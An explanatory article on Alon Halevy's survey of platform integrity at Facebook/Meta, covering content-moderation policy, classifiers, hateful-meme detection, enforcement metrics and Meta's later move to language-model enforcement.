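# Alon Halevy's work at Meta on platform integrity and harmful content

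## What does "integrity" mean in Halevy's work, and how are the rules enforced?

Social media companies use "integrity" to mean keeping content and behaviour on a platform within its published rules. The work covers hate speech, misinformation, drug sales, financial scams, child exploitation, fake accounts and dozens of other abuses. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist and then a director at Facebook AI, wrote a survey of the field with seven colleagues. It explains how artificial intelligence helps to find and limit such material, based on their experience at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.

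Halevy came to integrity work from database research. He is best known for his research on data integration, which means querying many separately designed data sources as if they were one. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1993 and later became a professor at the University of Washington, where he founded the database research group, according to Underline's speaker biography, *Alon Halevy*. Google bought one of his companies in 2005, and he led Google's structured data research for ten years. He then ran Megagon Labs, which worked on AI for well-being, and joined Facebook AI in August 2019. He has been a Distinguished Engineer at Google Cloud since 2024, so his accounts of Facebook's systems date from an earlier job.

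### The survey and its two versions

Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues published the 32-page version of *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* in September 2020. A seven-page version with the same title appeared in the February 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The shorter version keeps the framework but leaves out most of the individual studies.

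Both versions carry the same disclaimer in a footnote. The authors draw on their experience at the company, but they do not present the survey as a description of how Facebook tackles integrity or as the company's position. They name any Facebook policy or system they use as an example. Halevy also presented the material alone, first at the KDD data-mining conference in 2020, according to dblp's *Alon Y. Halevy*, and then in May 2021 at an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. In the transcript of the second talk, ADM+S's *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Media* (2021), he says that nothing in it is an endorsement of any technique by Facebook. The process described below is therefore the authors' simplified picture of a typical large network around 2020 to 2022, with Facebook as the main example.

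### A definition by policy

In the long version, Halevy and colleagues define the integrity problem as ensuring that uploaded content and users' behaviour adhere to the policies of the company that runs the network. These policies are public documents, such as the Facebook Community Standards and YouTube's Community Guidelines. The company decides the final wording, but local laws and input from outside bodies, such as the European Commission, also shape it. Halevy added in his talk that the rules sometimes go further than the law.

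In the ADM+S talk, Halevy gave a looser definition of integrity, calling it the field of keeping people safe on social networks. He said that a person should be able to visit one "and not feel violated in any way". A post that hurts someone without breaking a rule fails this standard, but it is not a violation under the written definition. This is true of much borderline content, meaning posts that break no rule but that many people would find offensive. Such content later became part of Halevy's argument for looking beyond integrity.

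Defining harm by policy gives human reviewers and engineers one written standard, so they can count errors without first agreeing on what harm is. But the standard changes whenever the company edits the policy. Facebook began to ban Holocaust denial only some months before Halevy's talk, so posts that had been within the rules became violations. "Kind of late, but better late than never," he told the audience. Facebook made a smaller change during the pandemic, when bogus treatments for COVID-19 began to circulate. It updated its guidance to make clear to reviewers that an existing policy against content leading to imminent physical harm covered these treatments.

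Such a definition also can't settle whether a policy is good. An audience member who studies hate speech against women raised this with Halevy, saying that her field's main concern was the material harm that members of a targeted group suffer when other people read such speech and act on it. Halevy answered that Facebook bans hate speech against protected groups for every reader, or at least against the groups that its policies name. She replied that the protection then depends on how well the company finds the posts and how it writes its definitions. The survey has a great deal on finding posts but very little on writing definitions.

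Halevy and his co-authors divide the difficulties of integrity into policy and technical ones, and they address the technical ones. The policy problem is how to weigh free expression against safety in almost every country at once, across very different political climates. In a 2021 CTech interview, *It is crucial to social networks to keep the content on the network safe*, Halevy described this as a balance between the safety of users and "giving people a voice". The technical problem is deciding whether a given post breaks an existing rule. The answer can depend on cultural context. Posts also arrive at enormous volume in more than 100 languages, and some of the people who write them study the defences and change their methods to get past them.

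The division makes the survey manageable, but the two problems are connected. Each exception that a policy team adds to protect legitimate speech is another distinction that software has to make. For instance, a picture of a bloody body probably breaks the rules, but it may stay up if it shows a birth and no private body parts are visible.

### What users may and may not post

Halevy and colleagues show how fine these distinctions are in a table that summarises parts of the Facebook Community Standards, listing forbidden posts beside similar ones that may be acceptable. The selection here follows theirs and reflects the rules as of 2020.

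| Area | Users may not | Users may |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Support organisations with violent missions, or incite violence | Explain how to make or use explosives where the purpose is clearly non-violent, such as science education or fireworks |
| Illegal trade | Sell firearms, marijuana or other illegal drugs | Debate the laws on such sales; gun retailers may advertise what their stores have for sale |
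| Safety | Encourage suicide or self-injury | Discuss these subjects and share their own experiences; a post about self-injury may stay up while there is a chance of helping its author |
| Hate speech | Attack people over race, religion, sex, disability and similar characteristics | Use some of the same words without hateful intent, for example in social commentary or to draw attention to hate speech |
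| Authenticity | Create fake accounts, spread false news, or post manipulated media meant to deceive | Express opinions; because the line between opinion and false news is fine, Facebook demotes false news and does not necessarily remove it |

An advertisement for marijuana and an argument for legalising it may share most of their vocabulary, so a filter that looks for forbidden words will confuse them. They differ in the writer's purpose. Slurs are harder to classify because the wording can be identical. People targeted by a slur often adopt it among themselves as a casual form of address, which Halevy and his co-authors treat as benign. Whether a post is an attack then depends on who wrote it and with what intent. Halevy and his co-authors concede that human reviewers often struggle to judge intent and that the task is even harder for software.

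Their example of an exception to a firm rule is the Pulitzer Prize-winning 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl in the Vietnam War. Almost everyone agrees that a network should ban nude photographs of children, but Halevy told his audience that this one is part of culture and that Facebook would allow it. Because the rule depends on nudity, a reviewer can apply the exception only by recognising the picture and knowing its history.

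Other rules concern conduct, and a single post may not show that anyone has broken them. A fake account can publish harmless messages. An adult who intends to abuse children may pose as someone else and join groups that attract them. Operators of account farms, which are large sets of accounts under common control, have used them to spread voter suppression campaigns. Some pages post innocent material until they have won a group's trust, then post violating content. Enforcement therefore depends on evidence from accounts and their connections. Facebook handled fake accounts in a separate workflow, and the authors argue that targeting the network effects of bad behaviour often gives significant leverage.

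Violations also turn up in comments, advertisements and private messages. Facebook placed extra requirements on political and social-issue advertisers, who had to confirm their identity and location, attach a "Paid for by" notice, and have their advertisements kept in a public library for seven years. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading private messages.

### From upload to verdict

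Halevy's case for automation starts with the volume of content. In the ADM+S talk, he gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate that checking all of it by hand would take 12.5 million people a day, on what he called very conservative assumptions. He did not state those assumptions. The reviewers would also need to know the languages involved. He concluded that AI is "a necessary part of the solution". The estimate supports the view that people alone cannot inspect everything, but it doesn't show that software judges posts well. In the process that he and his co-authors describe, people still decide the uncertain cases.

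A post enters that process when a user reports it or a classifier flags it at upload. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. If the score is very high, the system may remove the post immediately, without human review. Posts with less certain scores go to human reviewers, as do posts that users report. While a post awaits review, the network may downrank it, placing it lower in people's feeds so that fewer of them see it. This limits the spread of posts that turn out to break the rules, but it also reduces the audience for posts that turn out to be allowed.

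The reviewers are a large paid workforce trained in the details of the rules. Some answer a fixed list of questions about the post, which helps them justify a recommendation. The network removes the post if several reviewers agree that it breaks a rule. The reviewers' decisions are also used to train the classifiers, so a judgement on one post affects how the software scores later ones.

This arrangement reflects the view of Halevy and colleagues that integrity systems must lean towards recall, because violating content that stays up can severely harm individuals and society, and that reviewers should then make the final decisions. Recall is the share of all violating posts that a system catches, and precision is the share of the posts it flags that really are violating. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 break a rule, and a classifier flags 300 posts, including 90 of those 100. Its recall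 is 90 per cent but its precision is only 30 per cent, and reviewers would have to clear the other 210 posts, which broke no rule. Automatic removal has no such check, so Halevy and colleagues reserve it for posts with the highest scores.

When the system removes a post, Halevy said in his talk, it tells the author which kind of rule the post broke, though often without enough detail to show what was wrong with it. He thought these explanations were worth giving because a sizeable share of violations are unintentional, though he did not know the exact figure, and people who learn what they did wrong tend not to repeat it. The author can appeal first to Facebook, which compares the post with the policy again and reverses the decision if the classifier or the reviewers were wrong. The next level of appeal is the Oversight Board, a separate body that Halevy likened to a supreme court, but the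 vast majority of cases never reach it.

The network may also reconsider a post that has become popular, because a wider audience raises the potential harm and its reactions provide new evidence. Halevy and his co-authors suggest that a post with 15 disbelieving or fact-checking comments after 1,000 views is more likely to be a hoax. Besides removing or downranking posts, a network can make them harder to share, or hinder the searches that buyers use to find illegal goods and predators use to find children. It can also delete accounts, and it may have to call the police if a user seems to be about to attempt suicide.

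### Why misinformation took another route

Facebook handled suspected misinformation differently, sending what the system detected to outside organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, an independent body. These fact-checkers researched each claim and rated it based on the evidence.

The two versions of the survey give different reasons for this. In 2020, Halevy and colleagues wrote that factual claims require more expertise than ordinary reviewers have. In the 2022 article, they wrote that social media companies do not think it their place to rule on what is true. Halevy had already given the second reason in his 2021 talk, saying that no such company wants to be the "arbiter of truth". A company could make up for a shortage of expertise by hiring its own experts, but not if it objects to judging truth.

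Outside fact-checking was slow because there were far fewer fact-checkers than ordinary reviewers, and each claim took longer to research. Many misleading posts are small variations on claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, so engineers put significant effort into matching new posts to existing fact-checks. When a model found content identical to something fact-checkers had rated false, the system applied the same fact-check to the copy, which left fact-checkers free to work on new claims. Meta has since ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States.

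Even at its height, the arrangement gave fact-checkers only part of the decision. Facebook's systems and users flagged suspect posts, and Facebook's policies determined what happened to posts that fact-checkers rated false. According to a footnote in the 2022 article, misinformation that adds to the risk of imminent violence or physical harm falls under Facebook's Community Standards and does not go through the fact-checkers' workflow. Of Halevy's two examples of misinformation in the 2021 talk, the claim that Donald Trump had won the election would go to fact-checkers, while the claim that Clorox, a bleach, cures coronavirus would fall under the Community Standards, because a reader who believed it could quickly be poisoned.

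## How does the survey propose to recognise harmful posts, and where does detection fail?

Software usually scores a post before a reviewer or fact-checker sees it. Social media companies typically set up a separate team for each kind of violation when it became prominent, and by 2021 Facebook had some 50 kinds to deal with. The long version of *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* proposes organising the work around signals that many violations share. For example, a method for finding accounts that act in concert can help against both election hoaxes and scams, and it may also work on kinds of abuse that nobody has seen yet.

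### Before, in and after the post

Some evidence that a post is harmful is available before anyone reads it. A recent terrorist attack makes hate speech more likely, and an author who has broken the rules before may well do so again. If the post includes a video, someone may also have doctored it. Detectors check for faint traces that editing software leaves in the footage, or for missing signs of life in a face, such as blinking or blood flow. Both approaches depend on flaws in the forgery, and Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that forgery methods improve every year.

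The strongest evidence that a post is harmful comes from its own words, images, video and sound. Once it is published, reactions, comments and reshares provide more. The survey separates these ordinary responses from coordinated ones, in which a set of accounts promotes a post to make it look popular or authoritative. One method it describes groups accounts that act in suspiciously similar ways, such as sharing the same links. It is less clear how much automated accounts matter. Two of the cited studies concluded that bots play a large part in spreading dubious or false news on Twitter, while a third concluded that false stories spread just as well without them.

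### Text in a hundred languages

Older text classifiers relied on particular words or phrases and largely ignored context. Halevy and colleagues emphasise pretrained language models such as BERT, which learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text with some words hidden, and learns to guess them from the words on either side. Given "The cat _ on _ mat", it should supply "sat" and "the". In fine-tuning, engineers adjust the same model on posts that reviewers have labelled, for instance as hate speech or not. Pretraining has already taught the model much about how words are used in context, so it needs fewer labelled posts. It also copes better with misspellings, including deliberate ones meant to confuse the software.

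No company can collect labelled posts for every violation in more than 100 languages. Engineers can instead take XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, fine-tune it on hate speech in English, and apply it to a language with few or no labelled posts. This works because models of this type learn similar internal representations for different languages. According to the survey, XLM-R's accuracy was on average only 1.5 per cent lower than that of models built for a single language. In the ADM+S talk, Halevy said there had been many violations in Myanmar and gave Burmese as an example of a language that had benefited.

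The 1.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence about moderation than it may seem, because it covers a variety of language tasks and an average can hide a poor result in a language with little text online. The 2022 version of *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* says only that some patterns of hate speech carry over between languages. A comparison of people to rats probably carries over, but a pun or a local nickname may not.

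The tone of a post can also be a clue to its purpose. The long survey describes work by Guo and colleagues, who found anger 9 per cent higher in fake news than in regular news and happiness 8 per cent lower. Differences this small can support other evidence but cannot decide a case. Potthast and colleagues could tell extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones by style, but their approach did poorly at identifying false articles.

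### Memes and missing knowledge

By 2020, computer vision classified many single pictures well. The survey shows pictures of fried broccoli and marijuana side by side, which Facebook's classifiers could tell apart. Halevy expected half of a live audience to guess wrong about which was which.

Many hateful posts are memes, meaning here images with words laid over them, and these are harder to detect. The words and the picture may each be harmless alone but harmful together. In the ADM+S talk, Halevy gave the example of a photograph of a cemetery with a caption saying that everybody from some ethnic group belongs there.

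Late fusion, the easiest way to build a meme classifier, scores the text and image separately with existing classifiers and then combines the scores. On the cemetery meme, both scores may be low, and they don't capture how the caption relates to the picture. Early fusion feeds the raw words and image into one model before it predicts anything, so the model can learn what they mean together. That model may still rely too heavily on one modality, often the text, because almost every post has text and many have no picture.

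Early fusion may not be enough either. Another of the survey's memes shows a skunk with the caption "Love the way you smell today". Halevy told his audience that the meme is unkind but not hate speech. The insult depends on the fact that skunks produce a stinking spray, and neither the caption nor the picture conveys this. A model that has not learned this fact elsewhere cannot connect the two. Halevy and colleagues wrote that a solution would need a source of outside knowledge, a way to select the relevant fact, and a model that can combine it with the post. They called the problem unexplored.

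Facebook's production system at the time was Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, or WPIE. It combines the different parts of a post into an embedding, a list of numbers that indicates which policies the post may violate. Engineers trained it on dozens of violation types at once, so that what it learned from one could improve its handling of others. The training also keeps easy examples from outweighing difficult ones and balances the modalities, so that text does not outweigh images. WPIE applies the survey's organising idea, but the survey reports no error rates for it, so readers cannot tell how much the shared training helped.

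*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a public test from the same company, gives firmer numbers. It contains 10,000 memes designed to defeat classifiers that use only the words or only the picture. Annotators took memes from public groups in the United States and rebuilt them over licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they then tried to make a harmless version by changing just the image or just the text. The paper illustrates this with the skunk meme, which is not in the dataset, although Halevy said in his talk that it was. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, and so does keeping the skunk and changing the text to say that skunks have a very particular smell. A classifier that has simply learned to flag skunks will wrongly flag the second version.

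Half the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In 2020 trained annotators scored 84.7 per cent, the best model 69.5 per cent, and a text-only model 62.8 per cent.

That gap has nearly closed. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that handles text and images, from 63.4 to 83.5 per cent. They first used GPT-4o to look up background for each training meme on Wikipedia and to explain what the words and the picture each conveyed and how the two worked together. They then trained Qwen on these explanations, next on the labels alone, and finally on the memes for which its predictions were least certain.

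This comes close to what the survey proposed, except that the model learns the background during training and retrieves nothing when it classifies a new meme. Without the background stage, its accuracy was 80.4 per cent. The stage added the remaining three points, but they may not all be due to background knowledge, because the explanations also came with the correct labels.

A classifier that does well on one collection of memes may do badly on another. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports that four classifiers trained on memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement scored between 55 and 61 per cent on the Hateful Memes test, not much better than chance. The task was still to decide whether a meme was hateful, but the targets, jokes and pictures were different.

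### Evidence from reactions

When a post is ambiguous, the user's friends may understand it better than a classifier can. Halevy and colleagues illustrate this with two posts about suicide. In one, a user writes that she wants to kill herself, but her friends' replies make it clear that she was using a figure of speech, and the system's estimate of the risk falls as the comments come in. In the other, a user in pain only hints at a suicide attempt. Worried friends and relatives tend to be far more direct, with comments such as "Where are you right now?" or "we should call the police", and the estimate rises. These are example scenarios, so they don't show how often comments mislead the system.

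The pattern of resharing can also help detect hoaxes. The survey describes work by Monti and colleagues, who built a graph for each web link shared on Twitter. Each point on the graph was a user who shared the link, and lines showed who had reshared it from whom. The researchers added information about the users and their interactions, then trained a neural network to predict from the graph whether the link was a hoax.

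The network reached nearly 93 per cent on ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false story a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. This is different from the share of flagged stories that are false, which also depends on how common false stories are and how high a score the platform requires before it acts.

The model could detect false stories within a few hours of their appearance, but people keep seeing and sharing them during those hours. In the second suicide example, a delay could result in a death. But if the platform acted at once, it would also treat the user with the figure of speech as an emergency. Halevy and his co-authors accept that some posts may be impossible to classify when they first appear, but add that a late verdict still provides training data for future cases.

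### Where detection fails

Halevy and colleagues suggest looking at the relationship between two users to tell a benign use of a slur from an attack, since friends may use the word with each other in an empowering way. But in the ADM+S talk, Halevy said that privacy can mean not being allowed to infer a user's ethnic group. A system under that rule may have to judge a reclaimed slur without knowing the user's ethnicity, the most useful piece of context.

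Satire is difficult for a related reason. Halevy said that an analysis had traced many errors in handling misinformation to satire, because satirical and false stories often look very similar. When an audience member asked about satire that harms vulnerable groups, he said he had no great answer and that the wording of the policy would have to settle it.

Language also changes faster than training data. During the 2019 debate about migrants at the southern border of the United States, people posted hate speech about "the caravan" and coined words such as "caravandals", which were missing from the classifiers' training data. Engineers can respond only after someone notices the new word. They can then write quick rules that roughly label a batch of posts, and either train on those labels or send them to reviewers for correction.

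Classifiers have few examples of rare harms, such as human trafficking, to learn from. For child abuse images, companies share digital fingerprints of known images and search their platforms for matches. This method can't detect new images.

A policy change can make existing labels wrong. If a company widens its definition of political advertising, an advertisement for solar panels may fall under it, and engineers may have to retrain several classifiers. In the meantime, the company can delay the new rule, apply it quickly and make mistakes, or give reviewers more of the work. Halevy added that Facebook could not keep its labelled posts forever, so people had to keep labelling new ones. When reviewers were sent home during the pandemic, training data ran short.

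The labels also have faults. The survey gives the example of a reviewer who is more likely to label a joke as hate speech because it is about the reviewer's own ethnic group. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to repeat the bias, and testing it on labels from the same reviewers will not reveal the problem. Kiela and colleagues used trained annotators and still described the agreement among them as only moderate.

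The thin explanations Facebook gave to authors were partly a technical problem too. Halevy said that Facebook would need more explainable AI to point to the offending phrase and the group it attacked. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Explaining first had lowered accuracy in earlier systems. They trained the model first on a written policy manual, then on identifying the type of attack and its target, and only after that began training it on yes-or-no verdicts.

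The model that explains its answers scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes by F1, which combines precision and recall, while the same model trained to answer directly scored 75.0. Asking for an explanation therefore need not reduce accuracy. Human raters gave the explanations an average of 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, so a moderator or an author would still find many of them only moderately useful.

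### Can language models supply the context?

Many of these failures come from missing context. In the ADM+S talk, Halevy said he would love to see a "knowledge base of culture" covering long-standing conflicts between groups, the terms people have used for one another, and images that provoke a strong reaction in a particular community. He admitted it would be subjective and sometimes unpleasant to look at, and called it a medium-term challenge. In the long survey, he and his co-authors warn that a system should not assume everyone in a population is sensitive to the same content.

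Large language models offer another route, because they learn much of this material from their training text. But a model may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it when judging a post. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked four models to classify 500 memes from the Hateful Memes collection and to justify each answer. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled one racist meme as hateful, but it objected to a harmless stock phrase and ignored the words that suggested shooting Black children. All four models took a joke about a child with cancer literally and labelled it harmless. These were small or old models by 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the best current ones. They still show that a model can label a post correctly while misreading it, which matters if the platform sends the model's explanation to the post's author.

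*Small Cues, Big Consequences* also compares trained meme classifiers with leading general models of 2026. The classifiers still did better on HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19, and the general models cost too much to run on every post. On a new collection in which a small detail decides the label, the best trained classifier recognised hate with 71.4 per cent accuracy, against 70.4 per cent for Gemma 3, a general model not trained for the task. The gap was wider for sarcasm, where the trained classifier scored 79.2 per cent and the best general model in that comparison scored 66.9 per cent. General models improve from month to month, so they may soon overtake the classifiers.

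Safety filters make some of the strongest models hard to test. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison because the company's server blocked more than 30 per cent of the requests as harmful. Xu and colleagues excluded closed models for a similar reason. A platform would need access without those filters to use such a model as a moderator.

Xu and colleagues found that their own system still failed when a meme only hinted at its target. One such meme shows people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen, with a caption about making "vegetable soup". The model did not link "vegetable" to its use as an insult to disabled people, and without that link the caption is ordinary. As in the skunk example, the meaning depends on a fact that neither the words nor the picture states, in this case a social one.

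Some people choose coded references because they are hard to detect. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes one in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, its October 2026 public comment to the Oversight Board. An Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust is overlaid with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell gives this as an example of what language models will have to interpret, but doesn't measure how often they get it wrong.

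The juice-box code depends on an English pun, and the old and new Hateful Memes scores also cover only English, because the annotators discarded memes in other languages. Researchers have begun to build tests for other languages, such as *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark for hate in Arabic memes. A good English score does not show that a model can recognise the insults, jokes and old grievances of Arabic or Burmese speakers. For a language with few labelled posts, a platform would depend most on the model's own knowledge and have the least data to check it.

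## How is success measured, and how has enforcement at Meta fared since?

A test such as Hateful Memes comes with the correct answers, so researchers can count every mistake. On a live network, nobody has checked every post, so companies have to estimate how many break the rules. The same enforcement can look excellent or very poor depending on the measure they choose.

### The survey's measures

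The long version of *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* starts with prevalence, the share of content that breaks a rule and has escaped enforcement. A company estimates it from a sample. The simplest method counts posts, but a post with a million views can do far more harm than one with ten. Halevy and his co-authors therefore prefer to count views, a measure they call the prevalence of bad experiences. A company can also weight the views by severity, so that a fully nude photograph counts for more than a partly nude one, but it then needs a severity score for every post and type of violation. Even this measure treats all viewers alike, though the same post may hurt some much more than others.

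Two further measures describe the process. The number of automatic deletions shows how much work the software saves reviewers, but not whether it deleted the right posts. Appeals figures show the share of decisions that authors contest and the share of those that the company reverses. Reversals reveal some mistakes, but not those that authors never appealed.

The proactive rate is the share of the violating content acted on that the platform's systems found before any user reported it. It leaves out violating content that the platform missed, so the long version's description of it as measuring "how much violating content the system finds, versus the amount that is missed" is wrong. Suppose that users upload 1,000 violating posts and the network removes 50, of which its software found 48 before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 96 per cent, even though 950 violating posts stay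 up. The rate would be the same if the network removed 500 posts and its software found 480 of them first. The 2022 article keeps the measure but drops that description.

Prevalence counts what the system missed, but it works badly for rare harms because even a large sample may contain no examples. For child safety, Halevy and colleagues describe a substitute called the action rate, the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI flag. Like the proactive rate, it doesn't count what the system missed. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97 per cent of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Matching uploads against fingerprints of known images could produce a rate that high even if most new images went undetected.

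### The 2021 dispute over hate speech

In October 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published estimates from internal Facebook documents, in a report whose opening also ran on Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2 per cent of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3 to 5 per cent for hate speech and 0.6 per cent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

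Other outlets described the estimate differently. CNN (2021) reported that Facebook removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech, which sounds like a share of posts. It said this was because there was too much material for human reviewers and algorithms struggled when context mattered. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quoted the document as saying "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate". A share of views can differ widely from a share of posts, because a few posts may draw most of the views. On any of these readings, though, the systems dealt with only a small part of the problem.

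Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, arguing that removals were the wrong thing to count. Facebook also downranked posts it was unsure about, and it set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid silencing people who were describing or condemning hate speech. He preferred prevalence, which stood at about 5 views of hate speech in every 10,000 and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He gave no figure of his own for the share of hate speech removed. The proactive rate had risen from 23.6 per cent to over 97 per cent, but Rosen conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". This concession contradicts the long survey.

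Both sides' figures can be true. If removal prevented 5 per cent of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, and 5 views in 10,000 remained, then there would have been about 5.3 in 10,000 without removal. Prevalence would then have been low mainly because most of what people look at on Facebook is not hate speech. Downranking may have prevented many more views, as Rosen argued, but neither figure measures its effect separately.

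The documents also help explain the high proactive rate. Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Such changes raise the rate without improving detection. In the invented example, if reviewers had ignored the two posts that users reported, the rate would have risen from 96 to 100 per cent, and two more violating posts would have stayed up.

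A low prevalence can still mean a great deal of hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used Facebook's own data to estimate that views of hate speech could reach 10 billion a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook answered that the data did not support assumptions about the average user's experience.

An average also doesn't show who sees the material. Frances Haugen, the former employee who had copied the documents, told the UK Parliament that the danger was that hate was concentrated in a small part of the population. If all of those 5 views in 10,000 went to one user in twenty, and everyone viewed the same amount, those users would see hate speech once in every 100 views. Haugen also distrusted the prevalence figure because Facebook was bad at detecting hate speech. That objection is weaker, because the company estimates prevalence by labelling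 a sample rather than counting what its classifiers catch, though the estimate does depend on whether the labels are right.

### Encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, the company cannot even take a sample. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so any check has to run on them. Halevy and colleagues describe two ways to find images that the authorities already know are illegal. In one, the phone turns each image into a fingerprint that nobody can reverse and sends the fingerprint to the company, which compares it with a list of known illegal images. Images that don't match stay private. But the company could add anything to the list, and a government running such a service could use it to find people who send certain political memes. Auditing the list is hard when it covers child abuse images, because sharing them is a crime. In the other method, the company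 sends the list to the phones and no data leaves them, but the company must keep offenders from extracting the list.

For other violations, the phone would have to run a classifier small enough for its memory and battery. Engineers would train it on public data. The classifier's accuracy would normally decline over time, and the company would struggle to know when to fix it.

Differential privacy is a partial answer to this measurement problem. Each phone adds random noise to what it reports, so no single report proves anything about its owner, but the combined reports from many phones are still informative. The amount of noise depends on a privacy level called epsilon. At ln(3), the level Halevy and colleagues quote, a phone with a violation is at most three times as likely to send any given report as a phone without one. At that level, detecting events with a frequency of 0.1 per cent takes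 100 million samples, and detecting events with a frequency of 0.01 per cent takes 10 billion.

A simple scheme with the same privacy level shows why events ten times rarer need a hundred times more samples. Each phone reports whether it has received a violating image, but gives the true answer only three times in four. If a share p of phones has received one, the expected share of "yes" reports is 1/4 + p/2. That is 25 per cent when no phone has received a violating image and 25.05 per cent when 0.1 per cent of phones have.

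The company has to distinguish that difference of 0.05 percentage points from chance variation, which is typically about 0.004 points with 100 million reports. At a frequency of 0.01 per cent, the difference shrinks to 0.005 points, barely more than the variation. To make the difference as easy to detect as before, the company needs a hundred times as many reports, because the variation has to shrink tenfold and falls only with the square root of their number.

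Halevy and colleagues conclude that such methods are unlikely to measure the prevalence of child abuse images. They think the methods are more promising for problems that are more common, such as misinformation campaigns.

### From recall to precision

The survey's rule for public posts was that classifiers should favour recall and leave the final decisions to reviewers. Meta has since moved away from both parts of this rule. In January 2025, the company announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). It replaced outside fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. It also focused its proactive scanning on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. This leaves users to find more of the less severe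 violations.

By August 2025, Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent. That figure needs to be compared with the number of removals, because mistakes also fall when a company removes less. For example, a company that went from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25 mistakes would have cut mistakes by 75 per cent, but its error rate would still be 10 per cent.

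Precision, which Meta began to publish later that year, avoids this problem. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it acted on. The figure covers most enforcement actions. Social Media Today reported it as 90 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision for the first half of 2026 averages around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, which means about 8 or 9 of every 100 actions were mistakes.

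In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta also gives a much smaller error figure, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. The denominator is everything people posted, nearly all of it harmless. For every 100 billion items, a rate just under 0.1 per cent would still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals. On the same page, Meta says a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

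None of these figures shows how much violating content stays up, and a company can raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases. Prevalence is a better check. It was stable in most areas in the 2026 enforcement report. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose over the same period from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 per cent, roughly its level in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to world events.

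These numbers are evidence against the fear that less scanning would lead to far more violations on the platforms. But prevalence counts only what the written policy forbids, so if a company permits something it used to forbid, those posts drop out of the figure even though people still see them. Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training of these reviewers. In March 2026 the company said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and label the sample, a violation that both overlook will count as permitted content.

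Hutchinson (2026), however, reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This need not conflict with stable prevalence, because prevalence measures views rather than comments, and the group may count comments that Meta's rules allow. The finding is therefore better evidence of what people now post than of how well Meta enforces its rules.

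### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy each system only after the system consistently outperformed existing methods in tests, which include comparison with the most experienced reviewers. People still write the policies and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on final appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

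Some of the early test results are more informative than others. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, but without a total for such attempts, nobody can tell what share it stopped. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. This is stronger evidence because it covers both missed violations and wrongful decisions, though only for one rule. In a broader test, a system reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7 per cent, a smaller gain but one measured by what users saw. Meta also said that the new systems cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

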